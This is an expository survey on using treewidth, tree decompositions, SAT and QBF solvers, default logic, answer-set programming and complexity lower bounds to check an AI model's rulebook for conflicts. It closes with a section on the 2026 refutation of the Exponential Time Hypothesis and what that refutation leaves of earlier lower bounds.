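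The method depends on the algorithm needing only one bit to know whether a partly examined clause can still fail. That bit records whether some variable has already satisfied the clause. For a rule that at least three of ten managers must approve, the algorithm needs a running count instead. Samer and Szeider report an earlier result of theirs that rules out a fixed-parameter algorithm based on incidence treewidth alone for yes-or-no constraints of arbitrary form, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) extends the table method to some constraints that an algorithm can track with few states, such as a constraint on the remainder when the number of true statements is divided by a fixed number. The number of states then becomes a second parameter in the running time.

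### Courcelle's theorem

Designing tables for each new problem takes some ingenuity. *Courcelle's theorem* shows that suitable tables always exist for a very large class of problems, namely all graph properties that can be expressed in *monadic second-order logic*. This is a language with "for every" and "there is" that can refer to points, lines, and sets of points or lines. Each such property can be decided in time f(k) × n on graphs of treewidth k. Conflict-freeness is such a property of the incidence graph, once labels distinguish situation variables from action variables and negated occurrences from plain ones. Conflict-freeness requires that for every set of true situation variables, there is a set of true action variables that satisfies every clause.

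The proof translates the property into a tree automaton, a simple machine that moves up the decomposition from the leaves and assigns one of a finite number of states to each bag. This automaton can have too many states to be practical. Maniu, Senellart and Jog (2019) point out in *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)* that the translation is in general "non-elementary", meaning that its size can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials as the formula grows. Samer and Szeider already knew from this kind of logic that a fixed-parameter algorithm for their counting problem existed, but they designed their own because the one from the logic was infeasible in practice.

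*Courcelle's Theorem in Truly Linear FPT* (Korhonen, Lokshtanov and Saurabh, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides any such property in time O(n + m) + f(k, φ), where m is the number of lines and φ is the formula. The algorithm cuts the graph into many small pieces around the edge of the decomposition. It looks up the answer for each piece in a table computed in advance for every possible small piece. The huge factor is therefore added once instead of multiplying the size of the graph. This helps only when the graph is enormous compared with k and φ, which no rulebook is likely to be. For checking rules, Courcelle's theorem is most useful as a quick way to establish that a fast algorithm exists before anyone designs a practical one.

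### Finding a decomposition

The table method needs a decomposition of the graph, but any valid one gives the right answer. A decomposition that is wider than necessary only makes the check slower, so the method can be used without computing the graph's exact treewidth, which is NP-hard.

Theorists have found several algorithms that are fast when the treewidth k is small:

| Algorithm | Width found | Running time |
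|---|---|---|
| Bodlaender (1996) | k (exact) | 2^O(k³) × n |
| Korhonen and Lokshtanov (2022) | k (exact) | 2^O(k²) × n⁴ |
| Korhonen (2021) | at most 2k + 1 | 2^O(k) × n |

For a fixed treewidth k, Bodlaender's algorithm runs in time linear in the size of the graph, but the running time includes a factor of 2^O(k³). For k = 10, that factor would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ even if the hidden constant in the exponent were 1.

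Korhonen (2021), in *A Single-Exponential Time 2-Approximation Algorithm for Treewidth*, gives an algorithm that finds an approximate answer. It starts from a rough decomposition and repeatedly splits the largest bag into smaller ones. If the treewidth is at most k, any bag with more than 2k + 2 points can be split, because a small set of points divides the graph into three parts that each contain a limited share of the bag. If a bag of that size cannot be split this way, the treewidth must be greater than k. The constants are still large. *Optimized 2-Approximation of Treewidth* (2024) puts the algorithm's exponential factor at 1782^k and reduces it to 81^k, which is still about 10¹⁹ for k = 10.

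Doubling the width also roughly squares the number of rows in each table. A rule set with 300 variables and treewidth 10 would still be manageable at width 21, with about 1.3 billion rows in total, but one with treewidth 20 would not be manageable at width 41.

In practice, people mostly use simple heuristics that remove the variables one at a time. Before removing a variable, the heuristic joins all its remaining neighbours to each other, and the variable and those neighbours form a bag. The width is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is removed. Some order of removal always achieves the exact treewidth, so the difficulty is in choosing the order.

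In the clinic's graph, removing e, l, n and g in that order gives the bags {e, s}, {l, n}, {n, g} and {g, s}, and leaves the triangle {m, c, s} as the last bag. The width is 2. Removing s first would be worse, because s has four neighbours and its bag would contain five variables.

At each step, the *minimum-degree* heuristic removes a variable with the fewest remaining neighbours, while *minimum-fill* removes one that requires the fewest new lines between its neighbours. Maniu and colleagues compared such heuristics on 25 real-world graphs with up to several million points. Minimum-fill generally gave the smallest width, but minimum-degree came close and was faster. On some of the largest graphs, only minimum-degree finished.

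When a heuristic gives a large width, the graph may really be that tangled, or the heuristic may have chosen a poor order. A lower bound on the treewidth helps to tell which. Every graph of treewidth k has a point with at most k neighbours, and deleting points or lines, or *contracting* a line by merging its two ends into one point, never raises the treewidth. So if contractions produce a graph in which every point has at least d neighbours, the original treewidth was at least d. The usual method repeatedly merges a point that has the fewest neighbours into one of them, and records how many neighbours that point had. The largest number recorded is the lower bound. In the clinic's graph, merging e, l, n and g into their neighbours leaves the triangle, where every point has two neighbours. The lower bound is therefore 2, which matches the width already found.

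The two bounds often stay far apart on large graphs. For one road network with almost two million points, Maniu and colleagues could only narrow the treewidth to between 5 and 252. For rule sets, a simpler lower bound on the primal treewidth is the length of the longest clause minus one.

Exact solvers can sometimes find the exact treewidth of graphs with up to a few thousand points. Krone (2026), in *SAT-Driven Exact Treewidth via Safe Separators and Structure-Aware Encodings*, uses a SAT solver to search for an order of removal whose width is at most w. Krone's program first uses heuristics to narrow the range of possible values of w. It also splits the graph where this doesn't change the answer, for example at a single point whose removal disconnects the graph.

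On one graph with 87 points, the heuristics put the treewidth between 10 and 13, and the exact value was 13. Using these bounds cut a binary search over the width w from 59 to 39 seconds. Most of the remaining effort goes into testing widths close to the true one.

The approach did much worse on 100 graphs from PACE 2017, a competition for treewidth programs. These graphs had about 413 points on average. Within five minutes per graph, Krone's best version solved only the few whose upper and lower bounds already agreed, so the SAT solver never had to run. The competition's two winning programs, written specifically for treewidth, solved most of the graphs on the same computer. *Fast and Practical Single-Exponential Algorithms for Branchwidth* (2026) likewise notes that algorithms whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the graph are often preferable in practice to fixed-parameter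 algorithms, because the running time of fixed-parameter algorithms depends so heavily on k.

*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) tests SAT solvers specialised for the related problem of finding a removal order of limited width that also respects given precedence constraints. The solvers reconstruct the graph from the clauses and then fall back on randomised minimum-degree and minimum-fill searches. One solved three of five validation instances and the baseline solved two, but five instances are too few to show much. This solver also cannot prove that no order exists when it fails to find one.

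For a rule set with a few hundred variables, it therefore makes sense to run both heuristics and a contraction-based lower bound. A specialised exact solver is worth trying only if the tables would be feasible at the lower bound but not at the width the heuristics found.

### Solvers that never see a decomposition

Most people who check rules by computer will use an ordinary SAT solver, which does not use tree decompositions. *Clause-learning* solvers guess values for variables one by one and work out the consequences. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the combination of values responsible and adds a new clause forbidding it. From time to time it restarts, dropping its current guesses but keeping the clauses it has learned.

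Every clause such a solver learns follows by *resolution*, which takes one clause containing a variable and another containing its negation, and combines their remaining parts into a new clause. In the clinic, R3 (¬s ∨ g) and R4 (¬g ∨ n) give ¬s ∨ n, which means that if you share the record, you must notify the guardian. Combining this with R5 gives ¬s ∨ ¬l, and combining that with R1 gives ¬e ∨ ¬l, so no action can obey the rules when there is both an emergency and a legal hold. If the facts include e and l, two more steps produce the empty clause, which is a contradiction.

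None of these derived clauses has more than two variables. In general, a contradictory list of clauses with treewidth k always has a resolution proof in which no clause has more than k + 1 variables. This limit corresponds to the limit on the size of the tables. *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (Atserias, Fichte and Thurley, 2011) shows that a clause-learning solver can exploit such a proof without searching for it.

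The paper's solver guesses at random and restarts after every conflict. Suppose one step of the short proof derives a clause with k variables, out of n in all. The solver's first k guesses expose this clause with a probability of at least 1/(4n^k), so the chance that they have still not done so after 20n^k restarts is below 1%. When they do, the solver may not learn the clause itself from the resulting conflict, but after enough such conflicts it behaves as if it had. The paper calls such a clause "absorbed". The solver absorbs the whole proof clause by clause until it reaches the contradiction.

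The solver can therefore decide any list of clauses with treewidth at most k in time O(k² × log(kn) × n^(2k+3)), with a probability of error that repeated runs can make arbitrarily small. This is polynomial for each fixed k, but k is in the exponent of n, so the result doesn't establish fixed-parameter tractability. With 300 variables and k = 10, the factor n^(2k+3) alone is about 10⁵⁷, compared with 614,000 rows for the table method. The theorem partly explains why low treewidth helps these solvers, but it doesn't guarantee that they will finish in a reasonable time.

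The theorem also assumes a somewhat idealised solver that restarts frequently, regularly makes rounds of completely random guesses, and never deletes a learned clause. Real solvers choose their guesses by heuristics and regularly delete clauses to save memory. The theorem still holds with heuristic guesses as long as random rounds come often enough, but Atserias and colleagues suspect that it depends on the solver keeping its learned clauses.

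Treewidth does not fully explain the speed of real solvers, either. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) measured how solving time grows across 766 families of industrial verification problems. In some families it grew linearly, in others polynomially or exponentially. The paper proposes another measure, the "proofdoor", as the first that both guarantees short proofs and matches solvers' behaviour on industrial problems. If a SAT solver quickly finds a permissible action, or proves that there is none, that answer holds for the situation it checked, but its speed is not evidence that the rules have low treewidth. To know in advance that the check will stay fast as the rulebook grows, someone has to measure the treewidth.

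## Does this still work with unknown situations, exceptions and weighing?

So far, the table method has tested plain clauses in one situation at a time. But rule writers do not know which situations will come up. They also write "unless" into many rules, and they may ask the reader to weigh harms against benefits. The tables can handle all of this, but they can grow much larger.

### Unknown situations

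Running the table method once per situation takes too long, so a checker has to handle all situations in one pass. When it leaves the last bag that contains a situation variable, it keeps a separate answer for each value of that variable, because the assistant does not control the value and the remaining possible settings of the other variables depend on it.

Each table now holds a *family* of sets. Each set contains the settings of the bag's variables that some situation leaves open. In the clinic, the three strands of the graph meet at s, the decision to share the record (1 for sharing, 0 for not sharing):

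| Rules | Situation | Values of s left open |
|---|---|---|
| R3, R4, R5 | no legal hold | {0, 1} |
| R3, R4, R5 | legal hold | {0} |
| R1 | no emergency | {0, 1} |
| R1 | emergency | {1} |
| R2 | adult, or consent given | {0, 1} |
| R2 | minor without consent | {0} |

Every situation selects one set from each of the three families, and the assistant needs a value of s that is in all three sets. In three of the eight possible selections, no value is in all three sets. These selections combine {1} from R1 with {0} from R2, from the R3–R5 strand, or from both. The clash with R2 is the two-rule conflict, and the clash with the strand is the four-rule conflict. If the checker also counts the situations behind each set, the three selections cover 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 situations, the same five as before.

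Merging each family into a single set would take less computation, but it gives wrong answers. Suppose one rule requires sharing in an emergency and another forbids it otherwise. The family at s is {1} and {0}. The intersection of these sets is empty, which wrongly indicates a conflict. There is none, because the assistant can see whether there is an emergency and act accordingly. Taking the union instead misses real conflicts, because it only tests whether the rules are satisfiable.

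Charwat and Woltran (2019), in *Expansion-based QBF Solving on Tree Decompositions*, describe a method of this kind for *quantified Boolean formulas*, which are true-or-false formulas preceded by blocks of "for every" and "there is". For rules, it works as follows:

- When the checker reaches a rule, it deletes the settings that break the rule from every set.
- When an action variable leaves, the checker drops it from every setting and merges settings that have become identical.
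- When a situation variable leaves, each set splits into two, one for each value.
- When two branches meet, the checker intersects every set from one branch with every set from the other.

An empty set at the root means that a witness situation exists. If the checker stores one example situation with each set, it can also report the witness.

The checker can discard any set that contains another set in the same family, because a situation that leaves fewer options open is at least as likely to cause a conflict. Charwat and Woltran use this kind of pruning. In the clinic, this pruning leaves only {0}, {1} and {0}, but the checker can then no longer count the witness situations.

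### Why the cost is doubly exponential

A bag of k + 1 variables has 2^(k+1) settings. Any set of these settings could belong to the family, so the family can contain up to 2^(2^(k+1)) different sets.

| Width | Settings of a full bag | Possible sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 256 |
| 3 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 2,048 | about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶ |

Pruning doesn't help much. At width 2, a family can still have 70 sets even when none contains another. The number of situations often gives a better limit. If only three situation variables have been processed and dropped, the family has at most eight sets, whatever the width.

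*Lower Bounds for QBFs of Bounded Treewidth* (Fichte, Hecher and Pfandler, 2019) credits Chen with the general result. A formula with a given number of alternating quantifier blocks can be evaluated in time polynomial in its size, multiplied by a tower of exponentials as high as the number of blocks, with the treewidth on top. Conflict-freeness has two blocks ("for every situation there is an action"), so its running time is doubly exponential in the treewidth. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, but Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted that hypothesis.

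A related method counts the situations in which at least one action obeys every rule. A rule set is conflict-free exactly when this count equals the total number of situations. For the clinic, the count is 11 out of 16. *Solving Projected Model Counting by Utilizing Treewidth and its Limits* (Fichte, Hecher and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for such counts that takes time O(2^(2^(k+4)) × n²). At width 2 the first factor is already 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is far out of proportion to a problem with sixteen situations.

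Actual programs do far better than these bounds. *Solving (Q)SAT Problems via Tree Decomposition and Dynamic Programming* (Woltran, 2018) reports tests of dynQBF, a solver that uses the families described above. The tests included 175 two-block problems from a 2016 competition, left over after a preprocessor had solved the easier ones. Each solver had ten minutes per problem.

| Width of the decomposition | Problems | Solved by dynQBF | Solved by the best other solver |
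|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80 | 86 | 79 | 41 |
| Above 80 | 89 | 12 | 69 |

A full family at width 80 would be enormous, but dynQBF stores each set as a *binary decision diagram*, a compact representation of a true-or-false function, and the families it handles are presumably much smaller than the maximum. Its lead at low width partly reflects one kind of problem, since all 43 problems that only dynQBF solved were about detecting fixpoints, and none of the problems came from a rulebook. For counting, Fichte and colleagues combine tables with ordinary solvers and handle some problems with an estimated width above 200.

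### Removing the actions first

The checker can avoid families if it removes every action variable before any situation variable. In the clinic, resolving away n, g and s leaves the clauses ¬e ∨ ¬l and ¬e ∨ ¬m ∨ c. These contain only situation variables, so the assistant can do nothing to make them true. The conflicts can be read directly from them: the first clause is false in an emergency with a legal hold, and the second is false in an emergency with a minor who has not consented. If no such clause had remained, the rules would have been conflict-free.

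This order of removal makes the bags larger. When we remove the last of the three action variables, it is connected to e, m, c and l, so the width is 4 instead of 2. In general, all the situation facts that bear on one connected group of actions end up in the same bag. If forty facts bear on such a group, the width is at least 40. The method suits rulebooks whose actions fall into many small, unrelated groups.

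In *Bilateral Treewidth for QBF*, Ganian and Gründel (2026) explain that *respectful treewidth* measures the width under this restriction. They propose a more general measure, *bilateral treewidth*, which lets an algorithm combine the two approaches by splitting on some variables and resolving others away. Their algorithm needs a suitable decomposition as input, so someone has to find one first.

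The problem gets harder when circumstances can change after the assistant acts. Suppose a patient can withdraw consent after the assistant has shared the record, and the assistant must respond. The question is then whether, for every situation, there is an action such that, for every later change, there is a permissible response. This question has four quantifier blocks, so the tower of exponents has height four. At width 2, ignoring constants, it equals 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with almost 20,000 digits. With no limit on the number of rounds, the problem is PSPACE-complete even for path-like graphs of constant treewidth. Ganian and Gründel attribute this to the fact that ordinary treewidth does not reflect the order in which the two sides choose.

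### Exceptions and defaults

An exception that depends only on facts usually makes checking only slightly harder, because it just adds a variable to a clause, as "except in an emergency" did to R2. Defaults are more difficult because they apply unless something shows otherwise, and that something may be the conclusion of another rule.

A default in Reiter's *default logic* has a prerequisite p, a justification j and a conclusion c, and means "if p follows, and nothing rules out j, conclude c". The clinic could rewrite R4 as "if the sharing is logged, and nothing rules out notifying the guardian, notify the guardian". During a legal hold, R5 rules out notifying the guardian, so the default doesn't apply. A *stable extension* is a set of conclusions produced by applying exactly the defaults that the set itself allows.

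Some sets of defaults have no stable extension. Fichte, Hecher and Schindler (2018), in *Default Logic and Bounded Treewidth*, give an example with two defaults:

- conclude "a or b" if nothing rules out a;
- conclude "not b" if nothing rules out "not a".

If both apply, a follows, which rules out "not a", so the second default should not have applied. If only the first applies, nothing rules out "not a", so the second should have applied. If only the second applies, nothing rules out a, so the first should have applied. If neither applies, both should have applied.

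Deciding whether a consistent stable extension exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The paper gives an algorithm that runs in time linear in the input size but triple exponential in the treewidth. For every default, the algorithm must check that at least one of these holds: its prerequisite does not follow, its justification is ruled out, or its conclusion is already included. It must also check that no smaller set of defaults would do, because otherwise some conclusions might be supported only by each other.

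Whether something follows from the conclusions depends on all the settings compatible with them, so the algorithm has to record sets of settings, and then sets of these records, one for each way of justifying a selection and one for each smaller rival. With three variables there are 8 settings, 256 sets of settings, and 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) sets of such sets. The algorithm is a large improvement on an earlier result based on Courcelle's theorem, which was at least quintuple exponential, but it guarantees a fast check only at very low width. It also covers just one set of facts, and checking all situations would add another "for every".

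*Answer-set programming* can take much less computation. Its rules have forms like "a if b and not c", where "not c" means that no rule supports c. An *answer set* is a set of statements that obeys all the rules and in which every statement has non-circular support. Deciding whether an answer set exists is NP-complete when each rule has only one conclusion.

*Treewidth-Aware Complexity in ASP* (Fandinno and Hecher, 2020) shows how the computation required depends on circular dependencies. For example, the rules "access is authorised if the request is approved" and "the request is approved if access is authorised" depend on each other. In plain logic, "access is authorised" and "the request is approved" can both be true. But each is supported only by the other, so an answer set must leave both out.

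A loop like this is easy to spot inside a single bag, but if it runs through many bags, no single bag contains all of it. The table then has to record the order in which the true statements in the bag were derived, so that the checker can verify that each rests on earlier ones. Eleven true statements can be ordered in about 40 million ways, whereas a plain SAT table for eleven variables has only 2,048 rows. This raises the running time from 2^O(k) to 2^O(k log k).

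Small loops add little computation because only the order within a group of mutually dependent statements matters. With groups of at most three, each of the eleven statements has three possible positions, which gives at most 3¹¹ = 177,147 combinations. Fandinno and Hecher prove a bound of 2^O(k log ℓ), where ℓ depends on the size of the largest group. Without loops, as in the clinic's chain from sharing to logging to notifying, the amount of computation is the same as for SAT.

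Exceptions that refer to each other don't count as loops here. "Share unless you call a colleague" and "call a colleague unless you share" give two answer sets, one for each choice. A single rule that offers alternatives, such as "share the record or call a colleague", can require more computation. Pichler, Rümmele and colleagues (2012) note in *Tractable Answer-Set Programming with Weight Constraints* that an earlier algorithm for programs with such rules is doubly exponential in the treewidth.

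### Priorities

A strict priority order is a simpler way to handle conflicts. If every rule has its own rank, the assistant can go down the list in any situation and keep each rule that is compatible with those already kept. This always produces an answer and takes one SAT test per rule.

A complete ranking of the rules removes the conflict, but the resulting answer may not be a good one. In an emergency with a legal hold, the order R1, R5, R3, R4 makes the assistant share the record and log the sharing, but not notify the guardian. The order R5, R4, R3, R1 also removes the conflict, but it makes the assistant withhold the record in an emergency. The useful check for a complete ranking is therefore which rules can be overridden, and in which situations.

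Many rulebooks have only a few ranks, each shared by several rules. The ranking then settles a minimal conflict only if one of the conflicting rules ranks below all the others. Suppose the clinic puts R1 and R5 in the top rank and R3 and R4 in the lower one. In an emergency with a legal hold, the assistant could either skip the log or log without notifying, and the ranking doesn't determine which. Checking each rank separately would miss this, because R1 and R5 are compatible, and so are R3 and R4. The checker has to test each rank together with all the ranks above it.

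Priorities can also split the problem if the higher rules settle a shared variable before the lower rules apply. Once s has a value, the clinic's graph splits into two parts, one with e, m and c and the other with g, n and l. Suppose the assistant first decides whether to share, using R1 and R2, with R1 taking priority. It then decides about logging and notifying, using R3 to R5, with R5 taking priority over R4. The checker can treat s as a fact in the second part, so it checks eight situations in the first part and four in the second, a total of twelve instead of sixteen. With twenty situation facts on each side, it would check about three million situations instead of a trillion.

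If both parts pass, the whole rule set is conflict-free, but a conflict-free rule set can still have a part that fails. Without the priority of R5 over R4, checking the second part would find a conflict whenever the assistant shares a record under a legal hold. Outside an emergency, the assistant could avoid this conflict by not sharing, but a check of the second part alone can't account for that.

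Writing the priorities into the rules as exceptions can increase the treewidth, as the emergency exception in R2 did. Putting R5 above R4 turns R4 into "if you log it and there is no legal hold, notify the guardian". This adds a line between g and l, but the treewidth stays at 2. If a low-ranked rule needs an exception for each of many higher rules, its clause will contain all their conditions.

### Weighing

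Some rules limit a total instead of requiring or forbidding a particular action. Suppose the clinic can send a hospital any of four parts of a record, with risk scores of 2, 3, 7 and 8, and a rule caps the total risk at 10.

To apply the cap, the checker must carry a running total from bag to bag. After the first part the total is 0 or 2, and after the second it is 0, 2, 3 or 5. The checker can drop any total above 10, so it never has to track more than eleven. This limit would hold even with forty parts, which allow about a trillion selections.

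The number of totals stays small because the cap is low. If the forty scores were 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the cap were high enough to match, every selection would have a different total. The table could then need about a trillion entries, even though no score has more than twelve digits.

Pichler and colleagues study answer-set programs with *weight constraints*, which require the total weight of the true statements in a list to lie between a lower and an upper bound. They prove that, with these constraints, deciding whether a program has an answer set is NP-complete even for the simplest graphs, those of treewidth 1.

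The proof uses the Partition problem, the task of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes the weight of one statement, and a single constraint requires the weights of the true statements to add up to half the overall sum. In the incidence graph, the constraint is connected to every statement and to the one rule that imposes it, so the graph is a tree and the difficulty comes entirely from the numbers.

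The clinic would face the same problem if it also required the parts it sends to have a total usefulness of at least 10, and each part were exactly as useful as it is risky. The total would then have to be exactly 10, which is half of 2 + 3 + 7 + 8. (Sending the parts with scores 2 and 8 would work, as would sending 3 and 7.)

A cap on its own is easier to check than the theorem might suggest. If nothing else depends on the total, a lower risk is always at least as good, so the checker needs to keep only the lowest total for each row of an ordinary table, however large the scores are. The problem becomes hard when the checker must satisfy requirements on two totals and improving one can worsen the other, or when it must hit one total exactly.

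Small bounds also make the problem tractable. Pichler and colleagues prove that the problem can be solved in linear time if constants limit both the treewidth and the largest bound in any constraint. One of their examples is choosing computer parts that cost $4,000, $2,000 and $1,000 on a budget of $5,000. They write the prices in thousands, so the largest bound is 5 instead of 5,000. With prices in dollars, a table of running totals could be about a thousand times larger. Scoring risks from 1 to 5 instead of in dollars can therefore make a rule set much easier to check.

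Their proof uses Courcelle's theorem. *Fine-Grained Bounds for Courcelle's Theorem* (Lokshtanov, Panolan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the theorem's constant factor is a tower of exponentials that gets higher with each alternation between "for every" and "there is". Carrying running totals directly is therefore likely to be more practical.

Rules that only count, such as "at least half of the managers must approve", give every statement a weight of 1. Pichler and colleagues give an algorithm for these rules that runs in time f(w) × n^(2w), where w is the treewidth and n is the size of the program. The width appears in the exponent because a bag can contain several counting rules, and each needs its own count of up to n. For a program of size 300 and width 10, n^(2w) is about 3 × 10⁴⁹. They also show that, under a standard assumption, there is no fixed-parameter algorithm based on treewidth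 alone. "At least three managers must approve" is much easier, because the count can stop at three.

A checker has far more possibilities to track when rules involve both weighing and unknown situations than when they involve only one. With three variables in a bag and a cap of 10, there are 8 × 11 = 88 pairs of a setting and a total, and so 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) possible sets of these pairs. If the cap is the only rule about the total, the checker can keep only the lowest total for each setting, which leaves 12⁸, or about 430 million, possibilities. These calculations assume that the rules provide scores. An instruction to "balance" privacy against usefulness provides none, so someone must supply the numbers before a checker can add them up.

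## Which proofs say that sparse structure is necessary?

The table method slows down sharply as the treewidth grows, but a cleverer method might not. To rule that out, computer scientists prove *lower bounds*, which show that no algorithm for a problem can beat a certain running time. Almost all of these proofs are conditional. They assume that some well-studied problem is hard, and show that a faster algorithm for the new problem would also solve the old one. For years, such proofs were strong evidence that low treewidth was close to the only structure that guarantees a fast check, but in October 2026 one of their main assumptions turned out to be false.

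### Variables with many values

The strongest results are about *constraint problems*, in which each variable takes one of N values and each constraint lists the allowed combinations for a few variables. SAT is the case where N is 2. Marx (2021) points out in *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* that constraint researchers often assume few values and many constraints, while database researchers assume few variables and a great many values. A rulebook can contain both variables with few values, such as "there is an emergency", which has two, and variables with many, such as "the department that holds the record", which might have 128.

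The table method works for any number N of values per variable, but at width k the table for a full bag has N^(k+1) rows. At width 10, that is 2,048 rows with two values and about 1.5 × 10²³ with 128. Replacing each 128-valued variable with seven yes-or-no variables doesn't help, because the bag then contains 77 of them and its table has the same number of rows.

The width is now in the exponent of N, and there is good evidence that no algorithm can avoid this. The *Clique* problem is to find k points in a graph of N points such that every two of them are joined by a line. This is a constraint problem with k variables, where each variable's value is one of the N points and every two variables must take joined points. The primal graph is a clique with treewidth k − 1, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for constraint problems of low treewidth would also be one for Clique.

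A problem is *W[1]-hard* if Clique can be translated into it so that the new parameter depends only on the old one. Few researchers believe that Clique is fixed-parameter tractable, and the usual assumption that it is not is written FPT ≠ W[1]. W[1]-hardness is therefore evidence against a fixed-parameter algorithm, much as NP-hardness is evidence against a polynomial-time one.

Martin Grohe's *The Complexity of Homomorphism and Constraint Satisfaction Problems Seen from the Other Side* (2007) extended this from cliques to all graphs. The result applies to any class of graphs that a program can list. It covers all constraint problems whose primal graph is in the class, with any number of values and a fixed limit on the number of variables per constraint. The table method solves these problems in polynomial time if the treewidth of the graphs in the class has an upper limit. Otherwise, assuming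 FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time.

The full theorem also covers problems in which the same constraint recurs. Suppose the primal graph is a large grid with the same symmetric constraint on every line. If a pair of values satisfies the constraint, a solver can satisfy the whole grid by alternating the two values like the colours of a chessboard. The grid folds onto a single line, so the problem is easy despite the grid's high treewidth. Grohe's theorem therefore uses the treewidth that remains after folding a problem as far as possible.

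*Can You Beat Treewidth?* (2010), also by Dániel Marx, proved that no class of graphs with unlimited treewidth has an algorithm that takes time f(G) × N^o(k/log k), where G is the primal graph and k its treewidth. The exponent therefore has to grow almost as fast as the treewidth. This result depends on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), the conjecture that, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT (SAT with at most three literals per clause) needs time 2^(cn) on n variables.

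The idea is easiest to see when the primal graph is a clique. We can divide the n variables of a 3-SAT problem into k groups and treat each group as one variable whose values are the 2^(n/k) settings of its members. An algorithm that took N^o(k) steps would then solve the original problem in 2^o(n) steps, contrary to ETH. Most of the proof is about fitting 3-SAT problems onto other graphs of high treewidth, and this step introduces the log k.

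### Variables with two values

Neither theorem applies to SAT, because both need the number of values a variable can take to grow. In SAT, a primal graph can have very large treewidth and still guarantee a fast check. A large square grid is an example. A clause with three variables would produce a triangle in the primal graph, and a grid has none, so every clause has at most two variables. SAT is in P for such clauses.

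For SAT, the lower bounds instead limit how slowly the running time can grow with the treewidth k. Many of them relied on the *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH), the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is some clause length at which SAT with n variables cannot be solved in time 2^((1−ε)n). If SETH is true, no method is much faster than exhaustive search once clauses are long enough.

A graph with n points has treewidth k of at most n − 1, so an algorithm that solved SAT in time 1.99^k times a polynomial would solve every SAT problem in about 1.99^n steps, and SETH would be false. By the same argument, an algorithm with a factor of 2^o(k) would refute ETH. If SETH is true, no algorithm can improve substantially on the table method's factor of 2^k.

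Daniel Lokshtanov, Dániel Marx and Saket Saurabh proved similar bounds for graph problems in *Known Algorithms on Graphs of Bounded Treewidth Are Probably Optimal* (2011). For example, an algorithm that uses tables takes about 2^k steps to find the largest set of points with no lines between them, and about 3^k steps to find the smallest set where every point outside it is joined by a line to a point inside it. If SETH is true, no algorithm can replace the 2 or the 3 with a smaller number.

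Finding a good decomposition is also hard. In *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* (2025), Édouard Bonnet proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of 1.00005 of the treewidth. For treewidths below 20,000, getting within that factor means finding the exact value, because an error of one is already too large. Bonnet also proved that, under ETH, computing the exact treewidth of a graph with n points takes time exponential in n.

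### The refutation of ETH

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October 2026 that ETH is false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For clauses of any fixed maximum length, OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions of a list of m clauses with n variables in time

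(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. This refutes ETH and therefore also SETH, which implies ETH. OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. That proof gives a slightly slower running time, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, but it still refutes ETH.

A research model at Anthropic had independently found such an algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Simpler proofs soon followed. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one by Shiva Kintali, which gives, for every fixed ε > 0, an algorithm that takes 2^(εn) steps times a polynomial. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, according to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

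None of this speeds up any real check. Stefan Szeider, who co-developed the counting algorithm for incidence graphs, calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. For the simpler version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10¹⁰) variables, a number with about three billion digits. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm overtakes exhaustive search at 10^10000 variables.

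Older algorithms already beat exhaustive search at ordinary sizes, so the new ones need problems at least as large to overtake them as to overtake exhaustive search. Cook mentions a branching algorithm from 1985 that solves 3-SAT in about 1.618^n steps. For 300 variables that is about 5 × 10⁶², compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ for exhaustive search. The form of OpenAI's bound alone shows that its advantage grows slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the bound for 300 variables would be 2^318, which is worse than the 2^300 for exhaustive search.

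### What is left of the lower bounds

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) cites Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger. Fedor Fomin, who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, said the result would make his book obsolete, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). The effect on each treewidth result depends on what it assumed.

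| Lower bound | Assumption | Is the assumption still open? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether rules can be satisfied takes more than polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Yes |
| Only bounded treewidth (after folding) makes many-valued constraint problems polynomial | FPT ≠ W[1] | Yes |
| The exponent of N grows almost as fast as the treewidth | ETH | No, false |
| SAT needs a factor of about 2^k | SETH | No, false |
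| No polynomial-time algorithm gets within 1.00005 of the treewidth | P ≠ NP | Yes |
| Exact treewidth takes time exponential in n | ETH | No, false |

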